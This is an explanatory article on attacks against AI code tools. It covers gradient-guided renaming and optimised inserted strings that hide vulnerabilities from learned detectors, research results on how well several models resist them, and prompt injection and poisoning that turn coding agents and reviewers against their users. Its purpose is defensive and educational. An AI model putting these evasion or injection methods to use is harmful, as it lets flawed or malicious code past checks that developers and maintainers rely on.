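# Security risks of AI models in developer tools: evaded bug detectors, hijacked assistants and their effects

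## What are learned code tools, and why would someone attack them?

A learned code model is a machine-learning model that takes source code as input, either to judge it or to write more of it. Many everyday programming tools use such models. Some complete half-typed lines or make whole changes on request. Others comment on a colleague's code, search for security flaws or screen packages published by outsiders. Before machine learning, software did several of these jobs by following rules that engineers had written. A learned model instead relies on patterns in its training data, and its input includes text that has no effect on the running program, such as comments and the names programmers choose to help each other understand the code.

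Much of that input comes from strangers. Open-source projects accept changes from people their maintainers have never met, and most programs depend on packages by many other authors. An attacker who can predict how a model responds to a piece of text can put that text where the model will read it, to get a flaw past a check or make an assistant act against its user's interests.

### The path of a code change

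Suppose a small JavaScript library sends files from a folder to a website's visitors. A contributor wants to add a function that opens whichever file a visitor asks for by name. Her first draft never checks the name, so a visitor can request a file outside the folder, perhaps one that holds passwords. Security engineers call this flaw a path traversal.

A contributor who writes a function in an editor may already be using a learned code model. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, sort coding assistants into three generations. Completion tools, from 2020 to 2022, proposed the next lines from the code around the cursor. Chat assistants, from 2022 to 2024, wrote code in conversation. Since 2024 the leading products have been coding agents, which can read files, run commands and change a project as well as suggest text. Examples include Claude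 Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex CLI. With an agent, the contributor can describe the function in a sentence and leave the agent to write, run and correct it.

When the function works, she opens a pull request, a proposal that shows the maintainers which lines would change. A maintainer reads it, and so may a change reviewer, a learned code model that comments on proposed changes. On GitHub, the site that hosts many open-source projects, a maintainer can add Copilot as a reviewer the same way they add a person. According to GitHub, Copilot usually takes less than 30 seconds to review a change, and it labels each comment as high, medium or low severity.

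Meanwhile, the project's servers run automated checks on the proposal, a practice called continuous integration. Ordinary tests run the code and compare the results with those expected. The contributor's tests request only files inside the folder, so they pass. To search for security flaws, a project may also use a static analyser, a model-based detector (a tool that uses a learned code model to determine whether code is vulnerable or malicious), or both. If the reviewers approve and the required checks pass, a maintainer merges the change into the main copy of the project.

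The maintainer then publishes a new version to a package registry, a public store from which other people's machines download libraries. The main registry for JavaScript is npm. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) describes an automatic scan of each new package before anyone can install it. npm publishes the package, holds it for manual review or blocks it, depending on the result. The delay is typically about five minutes. Maintainers can also opt in to staged publishing, which GitHub introduced in May 2026. Each release then needs a separate approval with a second authentication factor, so someone who steals publishing credentials still cannot release a version.

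The last step is installation, when a developer elsewhere asks for the library and a package manager downloads it along with every package it depends on. Some packages include scripts that run during installation, and GitHub notes that attackers use these to steal credentials before anyone has run the library itself. A package scanner can also run at this step. Bustad's *Introducing Socket Firewall* describes a free tool from the security company Socket that intercepts each download and checks the package against Socket's records before the package manager unpacks it.

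### How a learned detector differs from a static analyser

A static analyser uses fixed rules, rather than a learned model, to look for defects in code without running it. For the file library, one rule might be to report every place where a value from a visitor reaches a call that opens a file, unless the value has first passed through a listed checking function. To apply this rule, the analyser marks the visitor's value where it enters the program and follows it through assignments and function calls. Renaming the variable from `x` to `safeName` or adding a comment does not affect this procedure.

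The weaknesses of such a tool lie in its rules. If the library opens files through an unusual function that the rule omits, the analyser reports nothing. If the contributor has written a correct checking function of her own, the analyser reports a flaw that isn't there. But an engineer can read the rule and predict which error will occur. Some analysers even guarantee, under stated assumptions, that they miss no flaw of a given class, but they produce more false alarms as a result.

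A model-based detector has no rule of this kind to read. In its simplest form, the model splits the text of the function into tokens, which are short pieces of words and symbols, and computes from them a probability for each possible answer. Write *x* for the whole text. The tool reports a flaw when

p(vulnerable | *x*) > p(benign | *x*).

Training has adjusted the model's weights, often billions of numbers, so that this comparison gives the right answer on most training examples. A file call with no check before it tends to raise the first probability. A variable called `safeName`, or a comment about an earlier check, may lower it, because such words appear more often in careful code. These statistical cues are often good, since programmers who write such comments usually have made the check. But *x* is the program's text, not its behaviour, so two programs that run identically can receive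 different answers.

No one has proved a limit on how often this happens. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, contrasts machine learning with modern cryptography, where mathematicians can prove some algorithms secure under certain conditions. Widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and engineers adopt most protections for them because those protections appear to work in practice.

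Newer products combine the model with other checks. Codex Security, OpenAI's tool for finding vulnerabilities, also runs tests and tries to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated environment before it reports anything, according to OpenAI's help page *Codex Security*. For the file library, this would mean requesting a file outside the folder. A successful attempt is much stronger evidence than a probability. But the tool can only confirm flaws the model has already flagged, so this step removes false alarms and does little to catch flaws the model missed.

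### Why teams use them, and the two ways they fail

A detector makes a false positive when it reports a flaw in sound code, and a false negative when it passes code that has one. False positives affect teams' choice of tools more, because teams see them every day. Suppose a project receives 10,000 changes, of which 10 contain a serious flaw, and a detector catches 9 of the 10 but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It produces about 500 false positives alongside 9 true reports, so fewer than 2 in 100 reports identify a real flaw. Raising the threshold for reporting would reduce the false positives, but the detector would usually miss more flaws.

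Makers of learned tools promote them largely as a way to relieve this burden. When OpenAI announced Codex Security, it argued that most AI security tools flag trivial or imaginary problems, and that telling a real risk from a harmless oddity requires knowledge of the particular project. In the file library, for example, the missing check matters only if a visitor's text can reach the function. Codex Security therefore begins by describing the project's entry points and sensitive data, then uses that description to guide its search. OpenAI reported that the tool scanned more than 1.2 million commits (recorded changes) in 30 days and identified 792 critical findings and 10,561 high-severity ones. It also reported that the tool's rate of false positives fell by more than half during testing, and listed flaws found in widely used software, including several memory errors in the encryption library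 GnuTLS. These figures are OpenAI's own, and none of them measures how many flaws the tool missed.

Malware writers disguise their code to get past fixed rules. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, observes that many development teams now rely on AI models to scan npm packages because they assume that a model handles disguised code better than static rules do. Speed is another reason to use AI models. Bustad reports that Socket's AI scan caught a malicious version of the package tinycolor within an hour of its publication.

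False negatives are harder to notice, and they occur even without an attacker. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026) tested several models on 5,000 C and C++ functions that all contained a known vulnerability. GPT-4o, now an old model, flagged 46% of them. A detector's clean detection rate is the share of known vulnerabilities it reports before any attack. This rate measures performance on ordinary code, written by people who were not trying to hide anything. An attacker needs only one false negative, on one chosen piece of code, and can keep changing that code until the detector misses the vulnerability.

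### Tools that advise and tools that block

How much a false negative matters depends on how the tool's result is used. Some tools only advise, while others act as a security gate, an automatic check that code or a package must pass before someone can merge, publish or install it. Sun and colleagues describe model-based detectors as pass/fail gates that already operate at scale and without human review. The tool makers' own pages make more cautious claims, at least about the default settings.

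Codex Security and Claude Code's review service both advise. Codex Security proposes a patch for a person to review and, according to OpenAI, does not change the code by itself. Anthropic's *Code Review* explains that the Claude Code service posts its findings as comments and that the accompanying check always ends with a "neutral" result, which never blocks a merge. The result is still neutral when the review crashes or runs out of time. A team that wants a gate can have its own checks read the number of serious findings and refuse the merge, but it must decide what those checks do when the number is missing. A gate that lets an item through when the check gives no answer is called fail-open.

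By default, Copilot's reviews do not count towards a project's required approvals. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September that administrators can now let Copilot's approval count as a human colleague's would, and can limit this to certain files. New commits cancel the approval.

Socket's package scanner does both jobs. In Socket's *Customizable Security Policies*, all three preset policies block known malware. If only the AI scan flags a package, the default policy warns the developer but allows the installation, while the strictest policy blocks it. Bustad cites false positives as a reason to let each organisation choose, and notes that the free version of Socket's firewall also lets through packages that haven't been scanned yet.

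ClawHub comes closest to the gate that Sun and colleagues have in mind. It is a marketplace for "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that extend an AI agent called OpenClaw. A language model analyses each new skill, and the marketplace automatically approves it if the verdict is "benign", adds a warning if it is "suspicious" and blocks the download if it is "malicious". When OpenClaw announced this system, it cautioned that a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked.

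### What an attacker wants

Security engineers begin with a threat model, a statement of who might attack a system, what they can change, what they know and what they want. Sun and colleagues use a narrow one, in which the attacker has code that a detector already flags as vulnerable and must get it past the detector with the flaw intact. Their model excludes human reviewers and systems that combine a language model with conventional analysis. For coding agents, Maloyan and Namiot assume an attacker who can only post an issue, a code comment or a web page that the agent will later read. Attackers have four main aims across the tools that a code change passes through.

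| What the attacker wants | Tools at risk | Input the attacker controls | Immediate harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missed flaw | Bug detector, change reviewer, package scanner | The submitted code, including its names and comments | Vulnerable or malicious code passes as harmless and moves to the next step |
| No verdict | The same tools | Content in the submission that makes the model refuse, fail or run out of time | Nobody learns what the code does, and a fail-open gate lets it through |
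| Control of the assistant | Coding agent, change reviewer | Files, issues, web pages and tool descriptions that the model reads while it works | The assistant leaks secrets, runs commands or alters the project with the developer's permissions |
| Unsafe suggestions | Completion tool, coding agent | Public code that enters the training data, or material that the assistant looks up | The developer accepts vulnerable code or installs the attacker's package |

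An attacker who wants a detector to miss a flaw usually uses evasion, which means altering the input so that the detector no longer reports it. NIST classes this as an integrity violation because the system still gives a result, but the wrong one. An attack that keeps others from getting a timely result is an availability breakdown. In June 2026, Cohen described malware designed to trigger an AI scanner's safety refusals so that the scanner would stop before it reached the harmful part.

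Attackers usually take control of an assistant through prompt injection, which means placing text in data that a language model reads, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. This is possible because the model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. A product's design can increase the risk. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot's reviewer takes its project-specific instructions from the branch that holds the proposed change, so that developers can try out new instructions before merging them. This also lets whoever proposes a change edit the instructions Copilot uses to review it. Unsafe suggestions can come from poisoning, which means planting material in a model's training data, or in the material it retrieves, to change its later behavior.

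### What an attacker knows

Attackers also differ in how much of the model they can inspect. In a white-box attack, they have the model's weights, so they can calculate how replacing one token would shift the probabilities of "vulnerable" and "benign", and repeat this on their own machine until the model's answer changes. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so in principle any attacker can mount a white-box attack on a detector built on one. The cost of computing still deters some of them. Sun and colleagues needed about 20 hours on a single H100, a data-centre processor, to optimise one type of edit against a model with 32 billion weights.

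If a commercial service keeps its model's weights secret, an attacker can only send inputs and read the answers, which NIST calls query access. This can still be enough to test and refine an attack. On a public pull request, the person who wrote the code can read the review tool's comments, and an attacker who subscribes to the same tool can test attacks on a private copy of the project without the maintainers seeing. An attacker who revises the input based on the tool's responses is called an adaptive attacker.

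An attacker can also target a closed model with few or no queries by preparing the edit on an open model and submitting it unchanged to the closed one. Researchers call it transfer when such an attack succeeds. Sun and colleagues achieved this against GPT-4o using edits prepared on an open model with 14 billion weights.

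## How can a program be rewritten so that a model misreads it but it runs the same?

An attacker can get a flaw past a detector by changing a program's text without changing its behaviour. Researchers developed the basic methods between 2019 and 2023 and tested them on the learned code models of the time. Larger language models have since replaced those models, so the success rates in this section are out of date, but the definitions and search methods still apply to later attacks.

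### The problem in symbols

Write M(P) = y when a model M gives a program P its correct label y. The attacker picks a wrong label t and looks for a second program P′ such that

M(P′) = t, and P′ behaves as P does.

Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) state the problem this way in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*. They call an attack targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and non-targeted if any wrong label will do. For a bug detector, y is "vulnerable" and t is "benign". These are the only two labels, so targeted and non-targeted attacks are the same.

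A program is usually said to behave as P does if both give the same output for the same input. *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code* (Bui, 2021) also uses this test. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they pass it. Attackers therefore start from P and make only behaviour-preserving edits, which are source code changes they already know will not affect the output, such as renaming a variable. They then search through the programs that such edits can produce.

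An attacker who is hiding a flaw also needs the flaw to survive the rewrite. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021) make this a separate requirement in *Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust*. It has to be separate in C because the language does not define what happens after a program writes past the end of a block of memory, so a rewriting tool can preserve all of a program's defined behaviour and still alter the bug. Li and colleagues had experts check 200 altered programs by hand, which took about 105 hours and confirmed that the original flaws were still there.

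### Why code is harder to alter than an image

An attacker can fool an image classifier by changing the brightness of many pixels, each by too little for anyone to notice. Code can't be changed this gradually, because there are no intermediate steps between names such as `input` and `output`, and a single wrong character can stop a program from compiling. To rename a variable, an attacker must change every occurrence to a name not already used in the function. A person can also see every edit. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* that code has no counterpart to an imperceptible change, and they require the program's behaviour to stay the same instead of requiring the edit to be small.

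That requirement still leaves the attacker a lot of freedom, because much of what a programmer writes is there for human readers.

| Kind of edit | Example | What the attacker must check |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Rename a variable, parameter or function | The new name is free, and every use of the old one changes |
| Comments and layout | Add or delete a comment, insert blank space | The language ignores the added text |
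| Code without effect | Declare a variable that nothing uses, or add a block under a condition that is always false | The added code never runs or changes nothing |
| Order | Swap two independent statements, or reorder a function's parameters | Neither statement relies on the other, and callers pass their values in the new order |
| Structure | Turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop, or split one function into two | Every value is still available where the code needs it |

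Yefet and colleagues only renamed variables and added unused ones, which is safe without deeper analysis of the program. Even with only these changes, a function with three parameters has about a trillion possible renamings if the names come from a vocabulary of 10,000. An attacker can't try them all, so the search needs a way to tell which names are promising.

### A toy detector

The following detector is invented, and far simpler than any real one. It reads this C function, which copies a visitor's text into a space of 16 bytes without checking the text's length:

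```c
void greet(char *input) {
    char buf[16];
    strcpy(buf, input);
}
```

The detector adds up weights for the features it recognises. An unbounded copy adds 1.8, a variable named `input` adds 0.6, and a fixed bias subtracts 0.9. Everything else in the function counts for nothing. The score is therefore

1.8 + 0.6 − 0.9 = 1.5.

A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), converts this score into a probability of 0.82 that the function is vulnerable. The detector reports any function above 0.5, so it reports this one.

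Now the attacker renames `input` to `trimmed`, a word to which training gave a weight of −1.4, perhaps because it mostly occurred in functions that shorten a text before copying it. The new score is

1.8 − 1.4 − 0.9 = −0.5,

which gives a probability of 0.38. The detector passes the function, and a text of 16 or more characters still overflows the buffer.

The attacker needs a new name with a weight below −0.9. A word with a weight of zero would have left the score at 0.9 and the probability at 0.71, well above the threshold. If words with low enough weights are rare, renaming at random will usually fail.

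### Finding the name with a gradient

In the toy detector, the attacker can read the best name off a list of weights. A neural network has no such list, because the effect of a name depends on the rest of the program. Yefet and colleagues found a way to estimate that effect for every name in the vocabulary at once.

Training uses a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the desired one. The gradient of the loss shows how the loss would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly, and the training program uses it to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. Yefet and colleagues instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input.

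There is a technical obstacle. A model usually stores a name as a row number in a table, and a slight change to a row number means nothing. They therefore represent the name as a list with one entry for each word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current name and 0 everywhere else. These entries can vary smoothly. If v is the list for the current name, the attack computes

v′ = v − η ∇ᵥ J(θ, P, t),

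where J is the loss that the model would have if the attacker's label t were correct, θ stands for the fixed weights, and η sets the size of the step. The result is a list of numbers and no longer a single name, so the attacker takes the word with the largest number, renames the variable everywhere and runs the model again. If the answer is still not t, the attacker repeats the step from the new name or tries the next-best words. For a non-targeted attack, the step goes the other way, to increase the loss for the correct label.

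On the toy detector, a large enough step would lead directly to the word with the most negative weight. On a real network, the gradient is only a local estimate, so the attacker has to check each candidate. The search took a few seconds at most. The same procedure can choose a name for a new variable that the program never uses.

Yefet and colleagues tried this on code2vec, a model that suggests a name for a Java method based on its body. For a method that sorted an array, code2vec correctly suggested "sort" with a probability of 98.54%. When they renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, it suggested "contains" with a probability of 99.97%. In a second task, closer to bug finding, a different model had to choose which variable belonged in a gap in a C# program. Renaming a variable in another method made it choose the wrong one. Both candidates had the same type, so the program would still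 compile with the wrong variable but would contain a bug.

The tests used only programs that each model had handled correctly before the attack. Guided renaming of one variable changed code2vec's answer in 94% of cases, compared with 66% for random names with the same number of tries. Adding an unused variable changed it in 78% of cases. Forcing a particular wrong answer was harder, and renaming succeeded in 17% to 90% of cases, depending on which of ten labels was the target. On the gap-filling task, attacks seeking any wrong answer succeeded in 42% of cases against one model and 16% against another.

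We can infer little about bug detectors from the 94% figure, because code2vec has many more ways to be wrong than a detector with two labels, which has only one. Yefet and colleagues note that code2vec picks from about 200,000 possible names, while the gap-filling models had at most five candidates.

The method also needs the weights of the target model or of a similar one. Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence that their edits transferred between models, but left the question open. Sun and colleagues later succeeded against GPT-4o with edits prepared on an open model, which shows that edits can transfer between much larger models.

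### Chaining several edits

A single edit may lower the probability without bringing it under the threshold. Suppose an attacker leaves `input` alone in the toy detector's example and adds an unused variable whose name has a weight of −1.4. The score falls from 1.5 to 0.1, which gives a probability of 0.52, so the detector still reports the function. A second such variable lowers the score to −1.3 and the probability to 0.21.

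Ramakrishnan and colleagues define an attacker who can do this, the *k*-adversary, who applies any sequence of k edits from a fixed list. Let q be one such sequence, including the words it inserts, and let Qₖ be the set of all of them. If w stands for the model's weights and L for its loss on the correct label y, the attacker looks for

max over q in Qₖ of L(w, q(P), y).

In the toy example, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of "vulnerable". Renaming `input` to `trimmed` raised the loss from 0.20 to 0.97.

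The attacker searches in two steps, because a gradient can help choose a word but not a kind of edit. The attacker first lists sequences of edits and applies each one, leaving blanks for the new words. One edit, for example, wraps the whole function in an error handler and leaves the error variable's name blank. A gradient step like the one Yefet and colleagues used then fills the blanks, and the attacker keeps the version with the highest loss. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used eight kinds of edit, which give 32,768 sequences of five. That was too many to run, so they sampled ten for each program.

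The tested models predict a method's name and were scored by F1, which combines the share of a model's predictions that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. On one set of Java programs, a recurrent network scored 32.3 out of 100 before any attack, 17.2 after one edit using a word chosen to mislead it, and 9.8 after five such edits. With random words, the scores were 23.5 after one edit and 15.9 after five, so one edit with a chosen word lowered the score almost as much as five with random words.

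The edits that insert text tended to do more harm than renaming. On another Java dataset, adding an error handler lowered the same type of network's score by 9.4 points, while renaming a local variable lowered it by 2.2. One edit on the list is questionable because it adds a line that prints a message, which preserves behaviour only if printed text doesn't count as output.

### Training against the worst edit

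The same mathematics gives a defence, called adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the average loss on the training programs as small as possible. Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who adapted the idea from work on image classifiers, replace each program's loss with the highest loss that an attacker could cause:

min over w of the average over (P, y) of [ max over q in Qₖ of L(w, q(P), y) ].

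The part in brackets is the attacker's problem from above. For each training program, it finds the sequence of edits that most reduces the current model's performance. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the model does as well as possible on these worst cases. The process then repeats, because changing the weights changes the worst cases.

In the toy detector, this training would shrink the weights on names. If no name had a weight below −0.5, the worst renaming would give a score of 0.4 and a probability of 0.60, and the detector would still report the flaw. But the detector could then make less use of names even when they are accurate and informative.

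Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a realistic model. Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that it belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient method. In practice, the model trains against the strongest attack that a quick search can find, and an attacker who searches longer may find a stronger one. For speed, the researchers trained their models against single edits, and the models also became more resistant to sequences of five.

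### Why models react to edits that change nothing

Models learn cues, such as `safeName` in the file library, that correlate with the label but neither cause nor prevent the flaw. The correlation holds as long as programmers choose names in the usual way, which an attacker has no reason to do.

Some of the variable names that Yefet and colleagues' search found fit this account. An unused variable called `upperhexdigits` changed code2vec's prediction from "sort" to "escape", and code that escapes special characters often handles hexadecimal digits. Another unused variable, `introsorter`, made the model predict "sort" for several unrelated methods, and introsort is a sorting algorithm. Other successful names, such as `ttypes`, have no obvious link to the model's prediction.

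Better evidence comes from a simpler attack that they ran for comparison. Without consulting the model, it counted how often each variable name occurred under each label in the training data, then picked the name most closely tied to the label the attacker wanted. This attack beat the gradient method at renaming variables for four of the ten target labels. For those four, the statistics of the training data were enough to predict what would mislead the model.

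Bug detectors have the same weakness. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) describes a simple classifier that received only the number of times each word occurred in a function. Word counts can't show whether a length check comes before or after a copy. The classifier still reached an F1 of 86 out of 100 on BigVul and 62 on Devign, two widely used collections of vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions. It scored only 11 on a third, DiverseVul, so how well the shortcut works depends on the dataset.

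*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) traces the problem to particular features of the data used for VulDeePecker, an early detector for C code. For instance, the size of a buffer could help a model predict the label, even though it doesn't show whether the program checks its input. Commas were among the most influential tokens, although they are common in both vulnerable and secure code. The paper concludes that VulDeePecker relied on combinations of such incidental features.

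### Testing detectors with edits and patches

If a detector relies on the cause of a flaw, an edit that preserves the program's behaviour should leave its answer unchanged, and a repair should change it. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested both predictions on six detectors, most of them from the top of a public leaderboard. All six were language models trained on code, such as CodeBERT and UniXcoder, and were very small by 2026 standards. Their accuracy averaged 65.7% on the ordinary test set of about 2,700 C functions.

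For the first test, Risse and Böhme applied 11 kinds of edit, one at a time, to the whole test set. The detectors' scores fell by 2.5 percentage points on average, but the drop varied widely between edits. Random renaming and extra blank space lowered scores by about one point or less. Changing the order of a function's parameters lowered them by 2.3 to 10.6 points, depending on the detector, and adding a second function and a call to it lowered them by 1.8 to 18.1 points.

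These losses are small compared with the 94% that guided renaming achieved against code2vec, partly because the models and tasks differ. Risse and Böhme also made the same kind of edit to every function, regardless of the detector's answer, and didn't search for the most harmful word or edit. An attacker can try all 11 edits on one function and needs only one to work, so the figures understate the danger from a deliberate attack.

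The second test paired each vulnerable function with its developers' repaired version. Average accuracy fell to 43.4%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, and the best detector reached 52.7%. A detector that gave the same answer for both versions in every pair would score 50%, because one answer would always be right. An average below 50% means the detectors got both answers wrong, flagging the repaired version and passing the vulnerable one, more often than they got both right.

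Risse and Böhme checked 100 of the functions labelled vulnerable and found that 23 contained no vulnerability, while another 9 remained undecided. With that many labelling errors, even a perfect detector would score below 100%, but it would still score above 80%.

Training a detector on edited code helped only against the same kind of edit. When Risse and Böhme used one kind of edit in both training and testing, the detectors recovered 69% of the accuracy lost to the edit. When the two kinds differed, the average loss was 3.2 points, worse than with no edited code in training. The detectors had apparently learned the marks that one kind of edit leaves on the text.

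### Hiding known flaws in real software

Li and colleagues went further and tried to hide flaws from detectors that had been catching them. They collected 6,803 C programs, trained four detectors on 80% of them and kept the rest for testing. The detectors used neural networks of several designs, all predating the move to large language models. To edit the programs, they used Tigress, a tool that rewrites C code automatically. They chose eight of its transformations, such as splitting a function in two, and ran each on every program.

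The detector that did best on unaltered programs declined the most. It missed 9.9% of the vulnerable functions in the original test programs, an average of 74.8% in the altered ones, and 68.1% in the two sets combined. The other three detectors missed between 12% and 19% in the originals and between 46% and 50% in the combined set. The first detector's false alarms also rose, from 7.0% to 19.9% of sound functions.

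Li and colleagues suggest that the first detector had larger losses because it examined small groups of related statements, while the others read whole functions. Reading fewer statements may help on ordinary code because it leaves out irrelevant lines, but an edit to those statements then changes a larger share of what the model reads.

Conventional tools also did badly on the combined set. Checkmarx, a commercial static analyser, missed 58.5% of the vulnerable functions, and the simpler Flawfinder missed 77.1%. These figures cover both original and altered programs, so they don't show how many flaws the analysers would have missed without the alterations.

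The last experiment used real software: the video library FFmpeg, the network analyser Wireshark and the encryption library OpenSSL. Li and colleagues trained the detectors on vulnerabilities reported before 2017 and tested them on ones reported from 2017 to 2019. After the edits, 19 known vulnerabilities evaded the first detector, and 8, 10 and 12 evaded the others. The attack therefore works on real software, but these counts don't give its success rate. They also can't be used to rank the detectors, because a detector that found more vulnerabilities before the edits had more that it could miss afterwards.

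Tigress makes heavy changes. In one published example from FFmpeg, it split a function in two, replaced a loop and gave the new pieces long, mechanical names that a human reviewer would probably question. If the review is fully automatic, no human is there to question them. Li and colleagues acknowledge the size of the edits as a limitation, and their experiments don't show whether smaller edits could hide the same flaws.

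## How well do current vulnerability detectors withstand such edits?

Small edits can hide a flaw from most of the language models that researchers have tested. Sun and colleagues left each vulnerable function almost intact and inserted one short string, for example as a variable's name or inside a comment. They tried five such edits on every function and counted a flaw as missed if any one of them hid it. Five of the six models missed at least 87% of the flaws they had reported before the edits. The sixth, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini (August 2025 version), missed 44%.

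### How the attack chooses its string

The 5,000 functions came from three public collections of vulnerable C and C++ code: 3,000 from PrimeVul and 1,000 each from BigVul and DiverseVul. Each model read one function at a time and had to label it vulnerable or benign without giving an explanation. Four of the models have open weights: Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights), StarCoder2 (15 billion), Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion) and CodeAstra (7 billion), which its developer trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini are closed.

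The five edits belong to four families:

- **Renaming.** The string replaces one variable's name throughout the function.
- **Comment.** The string goes into a comment above the function.
- **Preprocessor text.** In one variant, the string becomes part of the name of a macro, a C abbreviation, that nothing uses. In the other, it sits in a block that the compiler skips because a debugging option is off.
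- **Dead branch.** The string sits inside the function, under a condition that is always false.

To find a string that works, Sun and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a search method that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 for getting past the safeguards of language models. Like the search for variable names in the previous section, it uses gradients to pick promising replacements. Write x + σ for a function x with the string σ inserted. The search looks for the σ that makes

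log p(benign | x + σ) − log p(vulnerable | x + σ)

as large as possible on average over ten vulnerable functions. When this number rises above zero, the model prefers "benign". For the toy detector that read `greet`, it was −1.5 before the attacker renamed `input` and +0.5 afterwards. At each of up to 500 steps, the gradient suggests replacements for parts of the string, and the program tries 256 of the resulting strings on the model. It then fixes the final string and puts it into thousands of functions that played no part in the search.

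Sun and colleagues ran this search on a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 14 billion weights and used the results unchanged on all six targets. They also ran the search directly on three of the open target models.

### How many detections survive

Attack success here is the percentage of initially detected flaws that at least one of the five edits hid from the model. Complete resistance is the percentage that the model still detected under all five, so the two add up to 100%. The last column multiplies complete resistance by the number of flaws each model initially detected.

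| Model | Where the search ran | Detected before, of 5,000 | Attack success | Complete resistance | Still detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14B model | 1,552 (31.0%) | 99.68% | 0.32% | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Target | 1,552 (31.0%) | 99.87% | 0.13% | 2 |
| CodeAstra | 14B model | 3,454 (69.1%) | 95.00% | 5.00% | 173 |
| CodeAstra | Target | 3,454 (69.1%) | 99.88% | 0.12% | 4 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 14B model | 4,952 (99.0%) | 87.72% | 12.28% | 608 |
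| StarCoder2 15B | Target | 4,952 (99.0%) | 90.39% | 9.61% | 476 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 14B model | 1,121 (22.4%) | 99.38% | 0.62% | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 14B model | 2,300 (46.0%) | 87.00% | 13.00% | 299 |
| GPT-5-mini | 14B model | 3,681 (73.6%) | 44.04% | 55.96% | 2,060 |

CodeAstra detected 3,454 flaws before the attack and 4 after it. GPT-5-mini, the most resistant model, went from 3,681 to 2,060, a 44% drop that left it detecting only 41% of the 5,000 flaws.

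A buyer could not have used clean detection rates to judge whether GPT-5-mini or CodeAstra would better withstand the attack. Before the attack, the number of flaws they detected differed by 227. After the same strings were added to the code, GPT-5-mini still detected about twelve times as many flaws as CodeAstra. StarCoder2, which had the highest clean detection rate, also lost most of its detections. The two models with the lowest clean rates were also the least resistant to transferred strings, so clean detection and resistance are somewhat related, but a high clean rate did not guarantee resistance.

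One reason is that an attacker can choose whichever edit works best. The success rates of the individual edits, all with strings from the 14-billion model, show how much this matters:

| Model | Renaming | Comment | Unused macro | Skipped block | Dead branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7% | 64.5% | 96.3% | 99.0% | 59.8% |
| CodeAstra | 4.7% | 78.6% | 75.5% | 42.6% | 72.1% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 1.3% | 4.0% | 86.8% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
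| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 26.9% | 91.5% | 85.8% | 98.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4o | 31.1% | 65.5% | 42.4% | 71.6% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 10.6% | 18.3% | 21.6% | 28.1% | 17.6% |

Without the unused macro, StarCoder2 would have looked almost immune. With it, the model lost 87% of its detections.

GPT-5-mini has no such single weak point, and its failures overlap. If the five edits had succeeded independently of each other, the share of flaws surviving all of them would have been

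0.894 × 0.817 × 0.784 × 0.719 × 0.824 ≈ 0.34.

The actual share was 56%, so the edits tended to succeed on the same functions. If an attacker's first edit fails on GPT-5-mini, the next one is less likely to work than the table suggests.

These figures overstate how well the models would withstand a determined attacker, because Sun and colleagues put each string in only one fixed place per edit. Moving the comment from above the function to below it raised the attack's success rate against Llama 3.1 from 42% to 75%, using strings optimised on that model. Trying more positions or strings can lower complete resistance but cannot raise it.

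### What a detection was worth in the first place

A model that labelled every function vulnerable would have a clean detection rate of 100%. Sun and colleagues therefore also ran five of the models, all except StarCoder2, on 500 functions without a known vulnerability. CodeAstra flagged 70.0% of these functions and 69.1% of the vulnerable ones. On this evidence, it could hardly tell the two apart, so its fall from 3,454 detections to 4 is better evidence that a string easily changes its answer than that it lost a real ability to find flaws.

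GPT-5-mini flagged 73.6% of the vulnerable functions, but also 54.4% of the harmless ones. This tendency to label code "vulnerable" might partly explain why it resisted the edits. It can't be the whole explanation, because CodeAstra and StarCoder2 flagged code about as often or more often, and the edits still made them miss most of the vulnerabilities they had detected.

After the edits, every harmless function that a model had labelled "benign" was still labelled "benign". Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the strings cause targeted misses rather than merely scrambling the model's answers. But a string that pushed every answer towards "benign", regardless of the code, would produce the same result.

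### Optimised strings and random ones

Most meaningless text has little effect on these models. When Sun and colleagues filled the comment with random tokens, the comment hid 13.2% of the detected flaws. The optimised string, which was the same length, hid 91.5%, the same rate as for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B in the table above. An attacker who guesses will seldom find a string that works, as with names in the toy detector.

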